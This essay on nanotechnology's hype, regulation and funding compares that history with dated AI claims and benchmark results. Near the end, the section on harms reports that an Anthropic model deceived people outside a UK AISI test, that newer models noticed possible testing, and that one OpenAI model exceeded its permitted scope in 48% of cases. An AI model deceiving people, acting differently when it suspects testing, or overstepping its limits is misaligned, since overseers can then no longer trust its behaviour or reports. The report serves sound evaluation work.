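Particle size is a proxy trigger. Lawmakers often use proxies because they can't easily measure the harm itself. Police, for example, measure the alcohol in a driver's breath because they can't measure how badly the driver is about to drive. Some people just under the limit drive worse than others just over it, but most of us accept this because driving does get worse as alcohol increases. REACH also uses tonnage as a proxy, requiring a company to register a chemical only if it makes or imports at least a tonne a year. Some AI rules use training compute in a similar way. A proxy trigger is reasonable if it roughly follows the harm, or if it leads somebody to check for the harm at an acceptable cost.

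Andrew Maynard argued that size alone was not an adequate basis for regulating nanomaterials. He had once supported a regulatory definition, but in Nanowerk's *Why we don't need a regulatory definition for nanomaterials* (2011) he worried that politics and confusion were driving the debate more than the science of how these materials might cause harm. He took the argument to *Nature* that July. According to NANOTEC's *Don't Define Nanomaterials*, a summary from Thailand's nanotechnology centre, he argued that shape, porosity, surface area and chemistry also affect risk, so any single definition "will fail to capture what is important". Bergeson's *JRC-IHCP Argues for Definition of Engineered Nanomaterials* (2011) reports that he suggested regulators instead use a list of "nine or ten attributes" and act when one of them reached a certain value.

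Hermann Stamm of the Joint Research Centre replied in *Nature* that August. NANOTEC's *Risk Factors* quotes him as saying that the aim of a definition should be to identify a class of materials for attention, "whether they are benign or hazardous". He accepted that nanomaterials vary widely, but argued that they share a nanoscale structure that modifies their other properties.

Maynard seems right about risk, but his alternative, a list of ten attributes, would have been hard to use. Each attribute would be a proxy that triggers the rules and would need its own threshold, and a firm might have to measure all ten before it knew whether the rules applied. Regulators also can't simply start from toxicity, because they often don't know how toxic a material is until somebody tests it. The Commission calls a definition based on hazard self-defeating for this reason.

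Stamm's defence depends on what happens after the first test. Under REACH, a company with a nanoform has to describe it and supply safety data, so size leads to an examination of the hazard. A shopper learns only about size from a "(nano)" label on a cosmetic, though the law also requires the manufacturer to supply safety information. A register that only collects names and quantities is weaker still, unless officials later use it to investigate exposure or health.

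REACH's early years suggest that firms needed something to prompt them to identify nanomaterials in their registrations. The European Commission's *Possible amendments of Annexes to REACH for registration of nanomaterials* (2016) reports that only four of the thousands of registrations submitted by the 2013 deadline indicated that they covered nanomaterials. It attributes this partly to the lack of a definition when companies first registered and to uncertainty about test methods. But the Commission had published its definition well before that deadline, so firms needed specific instructions on what to do as well as a definition.

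Europe rejected novelty as a test, and novelty is also an unreliable sign of risk. In a later essay published by IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, Maynard warned that relying on novel behaviour to identify risk could make it harder to keep new materials safe as they become more sophisticated. Whether a particle behaves in a novel way does not determine whether it is harmful. The EPA's phrase "unique and novel properties" is therefore, like size, a proxy for risk, and it is probably harder to measure.

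### Tyres, toothpaste and old pigments

Because the European definition ignores novelty, it covers many old materials. EUbusiness' *Safe use of nanomaterials* (2012), a reprint of the Commission's answers to common questions, puts the world market for nanomaterials at around 11 million tonnes a year. Carbon black alone, with output of around 10 million tonnes, would make up about nine-tenths of that. Synthetic silica, which manufacturers put in toothpaste and use to clear beer, makes up another large share.

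Industry expected the definition to cover much more. The Nanotechnology Industries Association reported early estimates that half of all materials in use would count as nanomaterials. Those estimates look considerably exaggerated. In 2012 the Commission estimated that 20 to 30 nanomaterials were sold in Europe in significant quantities, and that firms made several hundred to a few thousand more in small amounts, often only for research.

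Regulators have a reason to ask about carbon black, even though it is an old material. Long use does not prove that a material is safe, as asbestos showed. The EU's scientific committee found in 2009 that carbon black and titanium dioxide show low toxicity, but the International Agency for Research on Cancer lists carbon black as a possible cause of cancer, largely because rats developed lung tumours after breathing it in.

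Regulators have less reason to ask about carbon black *as a nanomaterial*. Europe's nano-specific rules are meant in large part to stop companies from using tests on a coarse powder to show that a fine one is safe. Carbon black has hardly any coarse form, so researchers who tested it were mostly testing nanoscale particles already. Its makers have to sort and relabel their data, and regulators probably learn little. The rules should be more useful for a substance that firms sell in both coarse and fine forms, such as titanium dioxide.

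### The titanium dioxide case

Titanium dioxide was also the subject of a long court case that can be mistaken for a dispute about nanomaterials. In 2019 the Commission decided to classify certain titanium dioxide powders as suspected of causing cancer when people inhale them. The classification applied if at least 1% of the powder consisted of particles with an aerodynamic diameter of 10 micrometres (10,000 nanometres) or less. That threshold is a hundred times the upper size limit for a nanomaterial. Pigment companies sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the classification in November 2022.

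The case depended on a study in which rats inhaled titanium dioxide and developed lung tumours. If the dose was so high that dust overwhelmed the cells that clean the lungs, the tumours might be poor evidence of the risk from ordinary exposure. ECHA's risk committee therefore had to estimate how much space the dust took up in the rats' lungs. It divided the mass of the dust by 4.3 grams per cubic centimetre, roughly the density of solid titanium dioxide. But the particles had clumped together with gaps between them, so the same mass filled more space. If the clumps were half as dense as the solid, for example, they would take up twice the volume.

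The General Court held that the committee had made a plain error by leaving this out. France and the Commission appealed. On 1 August 2025, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the annulment because the committee had not considered all the relevant factors.

So the case did concern size in a sense, since only fine dust gets deep into the lungs and the particles in the rat study were nanoscale before they clumped. But nobody had to decide whether titanium dioxide was a nanomaterial, and the result would probably have been the same without the 2011 definition. The case is therefore poor evidence that size-based rules are misdirected. If anything, it is a warning about regulating specific hazards instead, because the Commission was trying to do that and still got the evidence wrong.

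Titanium dioxide in food is a better test of whether the definition hinders regulation. The EU banned it as an additive in 2022, after the European Food Safety Authority said it could not rule out damage to DNA. Fewer than half of the additive's particles were nanoscale, but the authority examined them anyway. The European Commission cites the authority's guidance for such materials as proof that regulators can still examine materials that fall below the definition's threshold, and that seems to be true at least in food.

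### How much was just hard measurement?

Many complaints about the definition are about how hard it is to measure small things. Chemistry World's *Report concludes that companies will need lots of methods to define nanomaterials* recounts the chemical industry's objection that the Commission had published a definition without approved ways to apply it. The Commission now accepts that no single method works for every material, and that one probably never will.

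Common laboratory methods measure many particles at once, for example by the light they scatter, and large particles dominate the result. Converting the result into a particle count works only if the particles have a regular shape and, for most methods, roughly the same size. Otherwise a laboratory may need an electron microscope to measure particles individually. Two good methods can place a powder close to the threshold on opposite sides of it.

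The 2022 revision added a shortcut that lets a firm rule out any material with less than 6 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre, the figure for spheres 1,000 nanometres across. The first powder in the earlier example has 21 square metres per cubic centimetre, so its maker would still need to count particles. The JRC has since published guidance with a decision tree, and in 2025 it announced reference samples of titanium dioxide and barium sulphate for laboratories to check their instruments.

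Most of this work would have been necessary under any serious rule. A toxicologist needs to know how big a powder's particles are to work out what it does to the lungs, and REACH often requires a full size distribution anyway. The definition adds a smaller problem by making it legally important whether 49% or 51% of a powder's particles are below the size limit, a difference that is very unlikely to affect anyone's health.

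Nobody has divided the spending into useful and wasted parts. The best illustration is the French multinational that notified more than 250 nanomaterials, which spent about 90% of its recorded costs on measuring particles. The bill was so high because the particles were difficult to measure, but the firm had to measure so many materials because the definition was based on size. The register that required this work did not itself assess the materials' safety.

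On this evidence, the fourth premise is partly true. The EPA's nanotube reviews were well aimed. The REACH duty to provide separate data for fine and coarse forms of the same substance is mostly well aimed too, although firms have had trouble complying. The registers are the clearest case of misdirection, because they covered materials on the basis of size and collected large numbers of notifications about familiar pigments and fillers without testing any of them for harm.

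## Whether the money was withdrawn

The second premise covers funding as well as regulation. Governments and investors who had paid for a revolution might have felt cheated and stopped paying. Something like this happened to British AI research in the 1970s. It didn't happen to the NNI, although some people never received the nanotechnology money they had counted on, and others lost what they had invested.

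### A quarter-century of budgets

Congress gave eight agencies $464 million for nanotechnology research in 2001. Annual funding passed $1.9 billion in 2010, fell by about a fifth over the next three years, and reached $2.248 billion in 2024. The figures below come from *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2014), by the Congressional Research Service, and from the National Science and Technology Council.

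| Fiscal year | NNI total | Safety research | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $464 million | – | – |
| 2007 | $1,424 million | $48 million | 3.4% |
| 2010 | $1,913 million | $90 million | 4.7% |
| 2013 | $1,550 million | $115 million | 7.4% |
| 2024 | $2,248 million | $54 million | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | $2,122 million | $49 million | 2.3% |
| 2026 (request) | $1,449 million | $15.5 million | 1.1% |

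The NNI has no money of its own. Each agency decides what to spend on nanotechnology, and officials add up the results, so the total partly depends on what agencies choose to call nanotechnology. NASA's figure for 2024, for example, includes science projects that it had not reported in earlier years. If the word had become embarrassing, agencies could have filed the work under materials science or electronics, which would have shrunk the NNI without ending any projects. They still reported more than $2 billion in 2024, which suggests that agencies still valued the label.

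The 2010 budget would be worth about $2.75 billion in 2024 dollars, so the 2024 budget was roughly 18% smaller in real terms. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* described the 2025 request of $2.2 billion as an all-time record, but that is true only without adjusting for inflation.

The cumulative total of nearly $47 billion includes the 2026 request and probably emergency money from the pandemic. *NNI Publishes Supplement to President's 2021 Budget Request* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2020) puts the total through 2021 at just over $31 billion. Five more years at $2.25 billion or less would add at most about $11 billion, bringing the total to about $42 billion. The remaining $5 billion closely matches the supplementary investments of the government's biomedical development authority, which were $2.9 billion in 2020, $1.7 billion in 2021 and $350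 million in 2022.

The fall in funding after 2010 is the best candidate for a backlash. Most of it came between 2012 and 2013, when the total dropped by $307 million, $256 million of it at the Department of Defense. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's supplement to the 2015 budget explained that defence projects had finished, especially at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research. It also cited the "sequester", a set of automatic cuts across the federal government in 2013.

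The other agencies' budgets support these explanations, though officials running a programme would naturally prefer them to "people were disappointed". The National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent $457 million on nanotechnology in 2010 and $459 million in 2013, and the NSF's spending barely changed either. A general loss of faith would probably have reduced those budgets too. The Defense Department's nanotechnology investment also recovered, more than doubling between 2016 and the 2026 request.

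Congress did fail to renew the programme's legal authorisation. The 2003 nanotechnology Act passed the House by 405 votes to 19, but it authorised spending only through 2008. The House voted 407 to 6 in 2008 to amend and renew it, but the Senate never acted, and several later attempts also failed. Congress kept funding the programme anyway, and funding peaked in 2010, two years after the authorisations ran out.

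### The cut proposed for 2026

President Trump's 2026 budget requested $1,449 million for the NNI, 32% less than the estimate for 2025. The same budget proposed deep cuts to most civilian science, so the NNI cut may not be a very late reaction to the hype. The Congressional Research Service tracked the proposals and Congress's response in *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026).

| Agency | Proposed change in nanotechnology | Proposed change in all research and development | Change Congress enacted in research funding |
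|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | −40% | −41% | +1% |
| National Science Foundation | −68% | −55% | −3% |
| Department of Energy | −18% | −16% | −0.4% |
| NASA | −52% | −34% | −2% |
| Department of Defense | +9% | +23% | +3% |

If the four civilian agencies had cut nanotechnology by the same percentages as the rest of their research, they would have taken about $626 million from it. The request took $686 million, so the general cuts account for roughly

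626 ÷ 686 ≈ 91%

of the reduction. Most of the remaining $60 million is at the NSF. It might reflect a low opinion of nanotechnology there, or it might just be that the NSF programmes facing the deepest cuts happened to fund a lot of it.

Congress rejected nearly all of this. The NNI has no budget line, so nobody voted on a figure for nanotechnology, and the final amount depends on what the agencies decide. If nanotechnology keeps its share of each agency's research money, the 2026 total will be about $2.1 billion, almost the same as in 2025. The total could be lower, though. The Congressional Research Service notes reports of cancelled grants, frozen funds and staff cuts, which might affect how agencies spend what Congress gave them.

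Administrations have made low requests before. *NNI Publishes Supplement to President's 2018 Budget Request*, by Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that follows chemicals policy, reported a request of only $1.2 billion for that year. Bergeson & Campbell also reported that, according to the following year's supplement, agencies had spent more in 2017 than the administration had requested. The 2027 budget again proposes less for civilian science, including 13% less for the NIH than in 2026, while favouring AI and quantum technology, according to Duke University's *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*.

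The White House now cites AI in its case for the NNI. The National Science and Technology Council argues that progress in AI depends on nanoscale science, mainly because AI needs more efficient chips. The administration favours AI, and would be unlikely to present nanotechnology as its foundation if it thought nanotechnology had been a con.

### Safety research grew, then shrank

If inflated fears had shaped the research programme, safety work should have displaced other science. Its share of the funding did rise, from under 3% in 2005 to a peak of 7.4% in 2013. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's supplement to the 2016 budget gives a higher figure, over 10% of that year's request, because it also counts safety work within joint projects on subjects such as sensors. The narrower count is easier to follow over time.

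Much of the rise in safety research's share of the budget came from the fall in the total. Between 2010 and 2013, safety spending grew by about $25 million while the whole programme shrank by $363 million. Even if that entire increase had been taken from other research, it would account for only 7% of the fall. From 2007 to 2010, when the programme was growing, safety research received about $42 million of an extra $489 million, leaving about $447 million for other work. Some scientists may have lost grants to toxicologists, but the budgets show no general displacement of other research.

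By 2024 the agencies were spending $53.9 million on "responsible development", the category that replaced the older one for environment, health and safety. The two categories may not match exactly, but the drop seems too large for relabeling to explain. The 2026 request would cut the new category by another 68%, more than twice the cut to the NNI as a whole. Nanotechnology funding for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which recommended a limit on carbon nanotubes in workplace air, would fall from $10.5 million in 2024 to zero.

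Some decline in funding is reasonable once researchers have answered the basic questions. But European authorities were still complaining in 2025 that they lacked data on many nanoforms, so there was work left to do. The worries people had about nanotechnology in 2003 did not keep funding for safety research from falling.

### Drexler's machines

Molecular manufacturing fared much worse than the rest of the field. Its supporters had never had any significant federal funding to lose, but officials still drew on the idea's appeal. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* points out that Clinton's Caltech speech quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who asked in 1959 what would happen if we could arrange atoms one by one.

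In the 2003 Act, Congress asked the National Research Council whether "molecular self-assembly" could manufacture materials and devices. That is a much easier question than whether Drexler's factories could work. In self-assembly, molecules drift together and settle into a stable pattern, as water does when it freezes. The Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) concluded that the process could make both materials, such as membranes, and simple devices, such as medical sensors.

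It then explained why this would not be enough for complicated products. Simple self-assembly has no way of correcting mistakes, so errors accumulate as the number of parts grows. Suppose each part has a 99.9% chance of ending up in the right place. The chance of a perfect object with 1,000 parts is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

With 10,000 parts it is about one in 22,000. Living cells and factories get around this by sorting parts, throwing out bad ones and limiting how pieces can move.

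The committee also examined Drexler's proposal. It found that his arguments used accepted science but were "outside the mainstream of both conventional science" and conventional engineering, because nobody could yet build the tools they required. It compared them to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to contemporary studies of space elevators. Tsiolkovsky was right about rockets, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison does little to settle whether Drexler's proposal is feasible.

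The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* presented the committee's call for experiments as encouragement. But supporters couldn't attract money without experiments, which they needed money to run.

This is the best evidence that somebody in nanotechnology lost funding because of inflated claims. Grey goo had made Drexler's ideas embarrassing to officials who wanted to win support for a respectable research programme. But many chemists also thought the machines he proposed wouldn't work, and a cautious agency might have refused to fund them even if nobody had written a frightening novel about them. In either case, only the people making the boldest claims lost funding.

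### Private investors

Private investors had less time to wait than the government. The National Research Council's *Economic Impact* (2006) warned that a discovery often takes 20 years or more to become a commercial product, but venture capital funds usually aim to return their investors' money in about ten. The same review cites an estimate of 1,200 nanotechnology start-ups in 2004, which had created about 6,250 jobs, or about five each. Nanotube makers had built at least twice the capacity they were using, so the returns on that investment were probably very low or negative.

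The best-known disappointment was Nanosys, a California company that tried to sell shares to the public in 2004. It hoped to raise about $100 million based on its patents and research contracts, but it had no products on sale. It withdrew the offering that August and blamed market conditions.

Critics took this as proof that the bubble had burst, but the weak stock market may also have played a part. In August 2004, even Google had to cut the price of its offering. Nanosys survived, found a business supplying quantum dots for screens, and sold itself to a Japanese chemical company in 2023. Its technology reached millions of homes, but not soon enough for investors who wanted a quick profit in 2004.

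The second premise is therefore false for public money. Governments did not punish nanotechnology for its promises, and the only severe cut anyone proposed was mostly part of a wider attempt to reduce science spending. The premise is more accurate for private investors, some of whom lost money on inflated capability claims. But investors lose money on new technologies all the time, and their losses did not stop the research.

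### When disappointment did cut funding

AI research has had funding withdrawn before, an outcome that nanotechnology avoided. In 1972 the Science Research Council, the main public funder of AI research at British universities, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. Lighthill worked on fluid dynamics and had no stake in AI. His 1973 report concluded that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised".

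Lighthill's main technical complaint was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that considers ten options at each of five steps has 100,000 sequences to check, and at ten steps it has ten billion. Methods that looked clever on a toy problem could therefore become useless on a real one, and he thought researchers had been too slow to admit it. He did see value in automating specific industrial tasks and in using computers to study the brain, but very little in the general-purpose robots that were supposed to connect the two.

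The council then cut its support, and substantial AI research continued at only a few British universities. Large-scale funding resumed in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which the government launched partly because Japan had announced an ambitious computing project. Quarrels among researchers at Edinburgh had also helped prompt the review, so disappointment wasn't the only cause. Still, this is a fairly clear case of a funder losing patience when large promises led to poor results.

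The structure of the funding probably mattered as much as the quality of the science. Lighthill needed to persuade only one council, while a sceptic who wanted to end American nanotechnology research in 2006 would have had to persuade a dozen agencies with separate budgets and different reasons for funding it. Nanotechnology had also produced coatings and catalysts that were useful whether or not anybody ever built an assembler.

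### Could AI outlast its own hype?

Investors have not withdrawn from AI. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in American AI companies at $109 billion in 2024, more than twice the $47 billion the NNI has received in total. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI, and in early 2026 they planned to spend more than $600 billion that year.

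*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* suggests three reasons nanotechnology survived when its public image failed. The useful science could be separated from the image of tiny robots, companies could sell the products under other names, and its funders were patient. Its author, who writes as an outsider to the AI industry, doubts that AI would do as well on any of these.

The essay argues that AI products are harder to separate from the field's larger promises than nanotechnology products were, because nobody needed nanobots to sell a television, whereas ChatGPT is both the famous demonstration of AI and the product on sale. This is only partly convincing. A company that uses a model to fix software or answer customers is paying for the result and may not care whether the model "thinks". The essay itself lists such uses. Separation is harder for shareholders, because the price of an AI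 company may include a large bet on artificial general intelligence. If that bet fails, the shares could be worth much less even if the software is still useful.

The author also thinks that AI would be hard to rename, because the name has always included the claim to build thinking machines. But researchers have already renamed it. The Alvey programme funded AI as "intelligent knowledge-based systems", and in the 1990s many people in the field preferred to say they worked on machine learning or speech recognition. Renaming would be easier for a bank with a fraud detector than for a company founded to build artificial general intelligence.

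Patience is the condition that AI most clearly fails. The NNI never had to repay anybody, so a grant that produced nothing in ten years was a disappointment and not a default. AI companies have to earn their money back, and quickly, because chips go out of date. Suppose that half of the $400 billion spent in 2025 went on chips that stay useful for five years. The companies would need

$200 billion ÷ 5 = $40 billion

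a year just to recover the cost of those chips, before paying for electricity or staff. Another year of spending at the same rate would add another $40 billion.

As the essay notes, the biggest investors are established technology companies, which makes the funding more resilient than it looks. Alphabet and Meta can cover large losses with advertising revenue, but a start-up that has to raise new money every year can't. The author expects a "violent repricing event" if the public stops believing in artificial general intelligence. Such a crash could ruin some AI companies while leaving their rivals with cheap data centres. That would be very different from 1973, when the people who lost their funding had no other business to support their work.

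## AI claims set against what AI has been shown to do

Whether investors lose faith in AI will depend partly on how far the claims about it exceed the evidence. That gap also helps determine whether the fifth premise holds, that AI resembles nanotechnology in the relevant respects. Officials promised a trillion-dollar nanotechnology market that nobody could measure consistently, and nobody built Drexler's assemblers. The precedent is a more useful guide if people have exaggerated AI about as badly.

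We can test claims about AI by comparing dated ones, from sceptics as well as promoters, with what happened next. The test is imperfect because a claim's outcome doesn't always reflect how carefully it was made. But if nearly all the errors ran in one direction, we would have reason to suspect the people making the claims.

### Mathematics

Mathematics has the clearest record, because an answer is usually right or wrong. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of problems for comparing AI models. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao expected such problems to remain difficult for AI for at least several years. Epoch AI then added a harder set called Tier 4.

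In July 2025 the best score on Tier 4 of the FrontierMath benchmark was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro raised it to 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.2 Pro raised it to 31% (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). The next record was 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. It also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to an article on the Chinese technology site QbitAI (henry, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*).

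The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another 7, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If every one of those faults had stopped a correct answer from counting, a perfect mathematician would have scored only

31 ÷ 50 = 62%

on the old version. So some of the jump from 38% to 97.6% probably came from mending the test. The rise from 5% to 38% came before the revision.

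OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, but the results don't suggest that its models had practised on those 28. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of them and 10 of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see.

During 2026 AI systems also began to settle open mathematical questions, which, unlike even the hardest benchmark problems, had no known answers. In May OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known question about points in a plane. In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, though Live Science reported a dispute about who deserved credit.

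Tao points out that announcements like these tell us little about how often AI succeeds, because companies publicise successes and keep quiet about failures. The announcements may also leave out the cost and how much mathematicians helped. Adamczewski and Bloom tried to fix this in *FrontierMath Erdős* by choosing 68 open problems in advance, mostly posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They gave each of five models up to $300 and 72 hours per problem, with no human help, and required a proof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

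AI solved two of 68 difficult problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's questions, picked the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting, and judged that a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The maximum budget for all 68 was $20,400, so the two solutions cost at most about $10,000 each. The count of two may be too low, since a model can find a correct argument and then fail to translate it into a form the computer accepts.

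Bloom earlier criticised people for using Erdős problems to measure AI, partly because many of the ones AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. He still thinks this is true of many of them, but he calls AI's solutions to three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, a "watershed moment".

Like Tao in 2024, skilled forecasters were cautious about AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it in July 2025.

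### Software

Companies' claims about their own products are a harder test of their honesty. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called the model the world's most intelligent and state of the art in several fields, including software engineering.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, published *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 3 September, the day the model launched. Astra scored 61 on the firm's general index, the same as its predecessor and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the firm's coding index it scored 67, while Fable 5.1 led with 70. The real improvement was in efficiency. Astra used about a third as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as its predecessor on the coding tasks.

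Lee used Epoch AI's index in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and reached a more favorable verdict. Astra came first overall, with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164, and set a record in mathematics, but it trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. So Astra was "most intelligent" on only one of the two outside indexes, and both put it behind in software. OpenAI may have been thinking of other tests, but a buyer could see the disagreement almost immediately.

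Although Astra placed second, AI now writes a great deal of software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the engineer Jarred Sumner described moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. According to Engineer's Codex, GitHub rebuilt the software behind its coding agent in three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines and spending about $120,000 on AI. The engineer who did most of the work estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two.

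AI is unusually well suited to rewriting existing software, because the old program shows exactly what the new one has to do. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades each change by a less clear-cut standard, whether a project's maintainers would accept it. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison, at 49.1%.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models on work they consider especially valuable, including chip design, law and finance, and the best model scored 12%. This is weak evidence of a wide gap between reputation and ability, because people who design a new benchmark usually pick tasks that current models fail. Low scores can also be temporary: the best score on Tier 4 was 5%, and models did far better 14 months later.

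After GPT-5 came out, Epoch AI pooled many runs by several models and estimated that less than 70% of the main FrontierMath set was within reach of the models of the time. The estimate was reasonable for those models but would have been a bad forecast for the next ones.

Promoters have missed their predicted dates in software too. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September this was true of, at most, some teams at AI companies. It has come much closer to being true since, at least in the leading laboratories, so it is fairer to call the prediction late than wrong.

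### AI that helps to build AI

The boldest predictions about AI depend on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. If this process became fast enough, estimates based on past progress would be too low.

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, an October 2026 safety report on a new model, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

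The following month the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression when he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks. But Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran on its own, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026).

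These accounts can both be true if "recursive self-improvement" means only that AI helps researchers write code, tune settings and find mistakes. Suppose programming takes a fifth of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes

0.8 + (0.2 ÷ 10) = 0.82

of the original time, an 18% saving, even though AI writes nearly all the code. Progress might also have slowed without AI's help, in which case a steady trend could hide a large contribution. And a company can release models more often without making each one better at a faster rate.

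Still, a safety report with measurements is better evidence than an interview given during a successful run of launches. Outsiders can't check either account properly, because they can't watch the company do the same research without AI.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that they asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and that expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They see a growing gap between open-ended work and tasks with answers that a computer can check, where AI has improved quickly. The mathematical record fits this, because few things are as checkable as a proof. The reviewers' verdict covers only the first tests, which the researchers plan to repeat as models improve.

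### Claims about harm

People have worried for several years that AI might help an untrained person make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this worry in a laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience tried to complete five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without some of their usual safety filters.

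Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6%). Before the trial, biosecurity specialists had predicted 27% and superforecasters 12%.

The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work was, but they may have been right about how much AI helps. They expected it to multiply the success rate by

27 ÷ 12 = 2.25

and so few people succeeded that the trial can't rule this out. Its 95% confidence interval for the same ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through most of the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true effect could be nothing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

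The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn novices into competent virologists over a summer. It provides little evidence about later models, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it to estimate the worst-case risk from the most advanced systems. A test of mathematical ability that ended at the same time would also have made AI look weak. But the models in the trial already did well on written biology tests and still gave limited help in the lab, so rising scores on such tests don't prove that novices can now do the lab work.

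Claims about cyberattacks have more support from events outside the laboratory. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. Nippon.com reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than 7. Many of these attacks may have involved AI, but the count doesn't show how many would have happened without it.

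The British agency also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but were not new types of attack, and that ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them. These findings support the warning that AI would make existing attacks easier, but give less support to predictions of unfamiliar attacks that nobody could defend against.

Some researchers also fear that AI systems will behave badly without anyone intending it. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model acted deceptively towards people outside the test, though the institute reported no harm. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute found that newer models from the same company did this less often. But the newer models' output also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, which makes their good behaviour harder to interpret.

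OpenAI reports better results for Astra. It tested whether models would go beyond their permitted scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. But OpenAI designed and ran the test and published the result in an advertisement for Astra, so an outside check would be stronger evidence.

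The largest risk claims still can't be tested this way. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, cites Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned publicly from Anthropic and said that AI might "kill us all by the end of the decade". Nobody can test that before 2030. Even then, survival wouldn't prove that AI couldn't have done it, and only a disaster would settle the question. Sinha thinks that both panic about rogue machines and utopian promises misdirect public concern. That may be right, but the lack of a test doesn't make a warning false.

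### Eight claims

| Date | Claim | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters: AI reaches Olympiad gold in 2035 | Two companies reached it in July 2025 | Failed: too cautious |
| November 2024 | Tao: FrontierMath problems will resist AI for several years | 97.6% on the hardest tier 22 months later | Failed: too cautious |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | By October 2026 AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code | Late |
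| 2025 | Specialists and superforecasters: 27% of novices with AI finish the core biology tasks | 5.2% finished them | Failed: too high |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | Met |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: Astra is state of the art in software engineering | Behind Fable 5.1 on two outside indexes | Failed: too bold |
| September 2026 | Coxon: AI could kill everyone by 2030 | – | Not yet testable |
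| November 2026 | Kavukcuoglu: self-improvement is a major factor in recent gains | The company's own October report found no significant speed-up | Not yet testable by outsiders |

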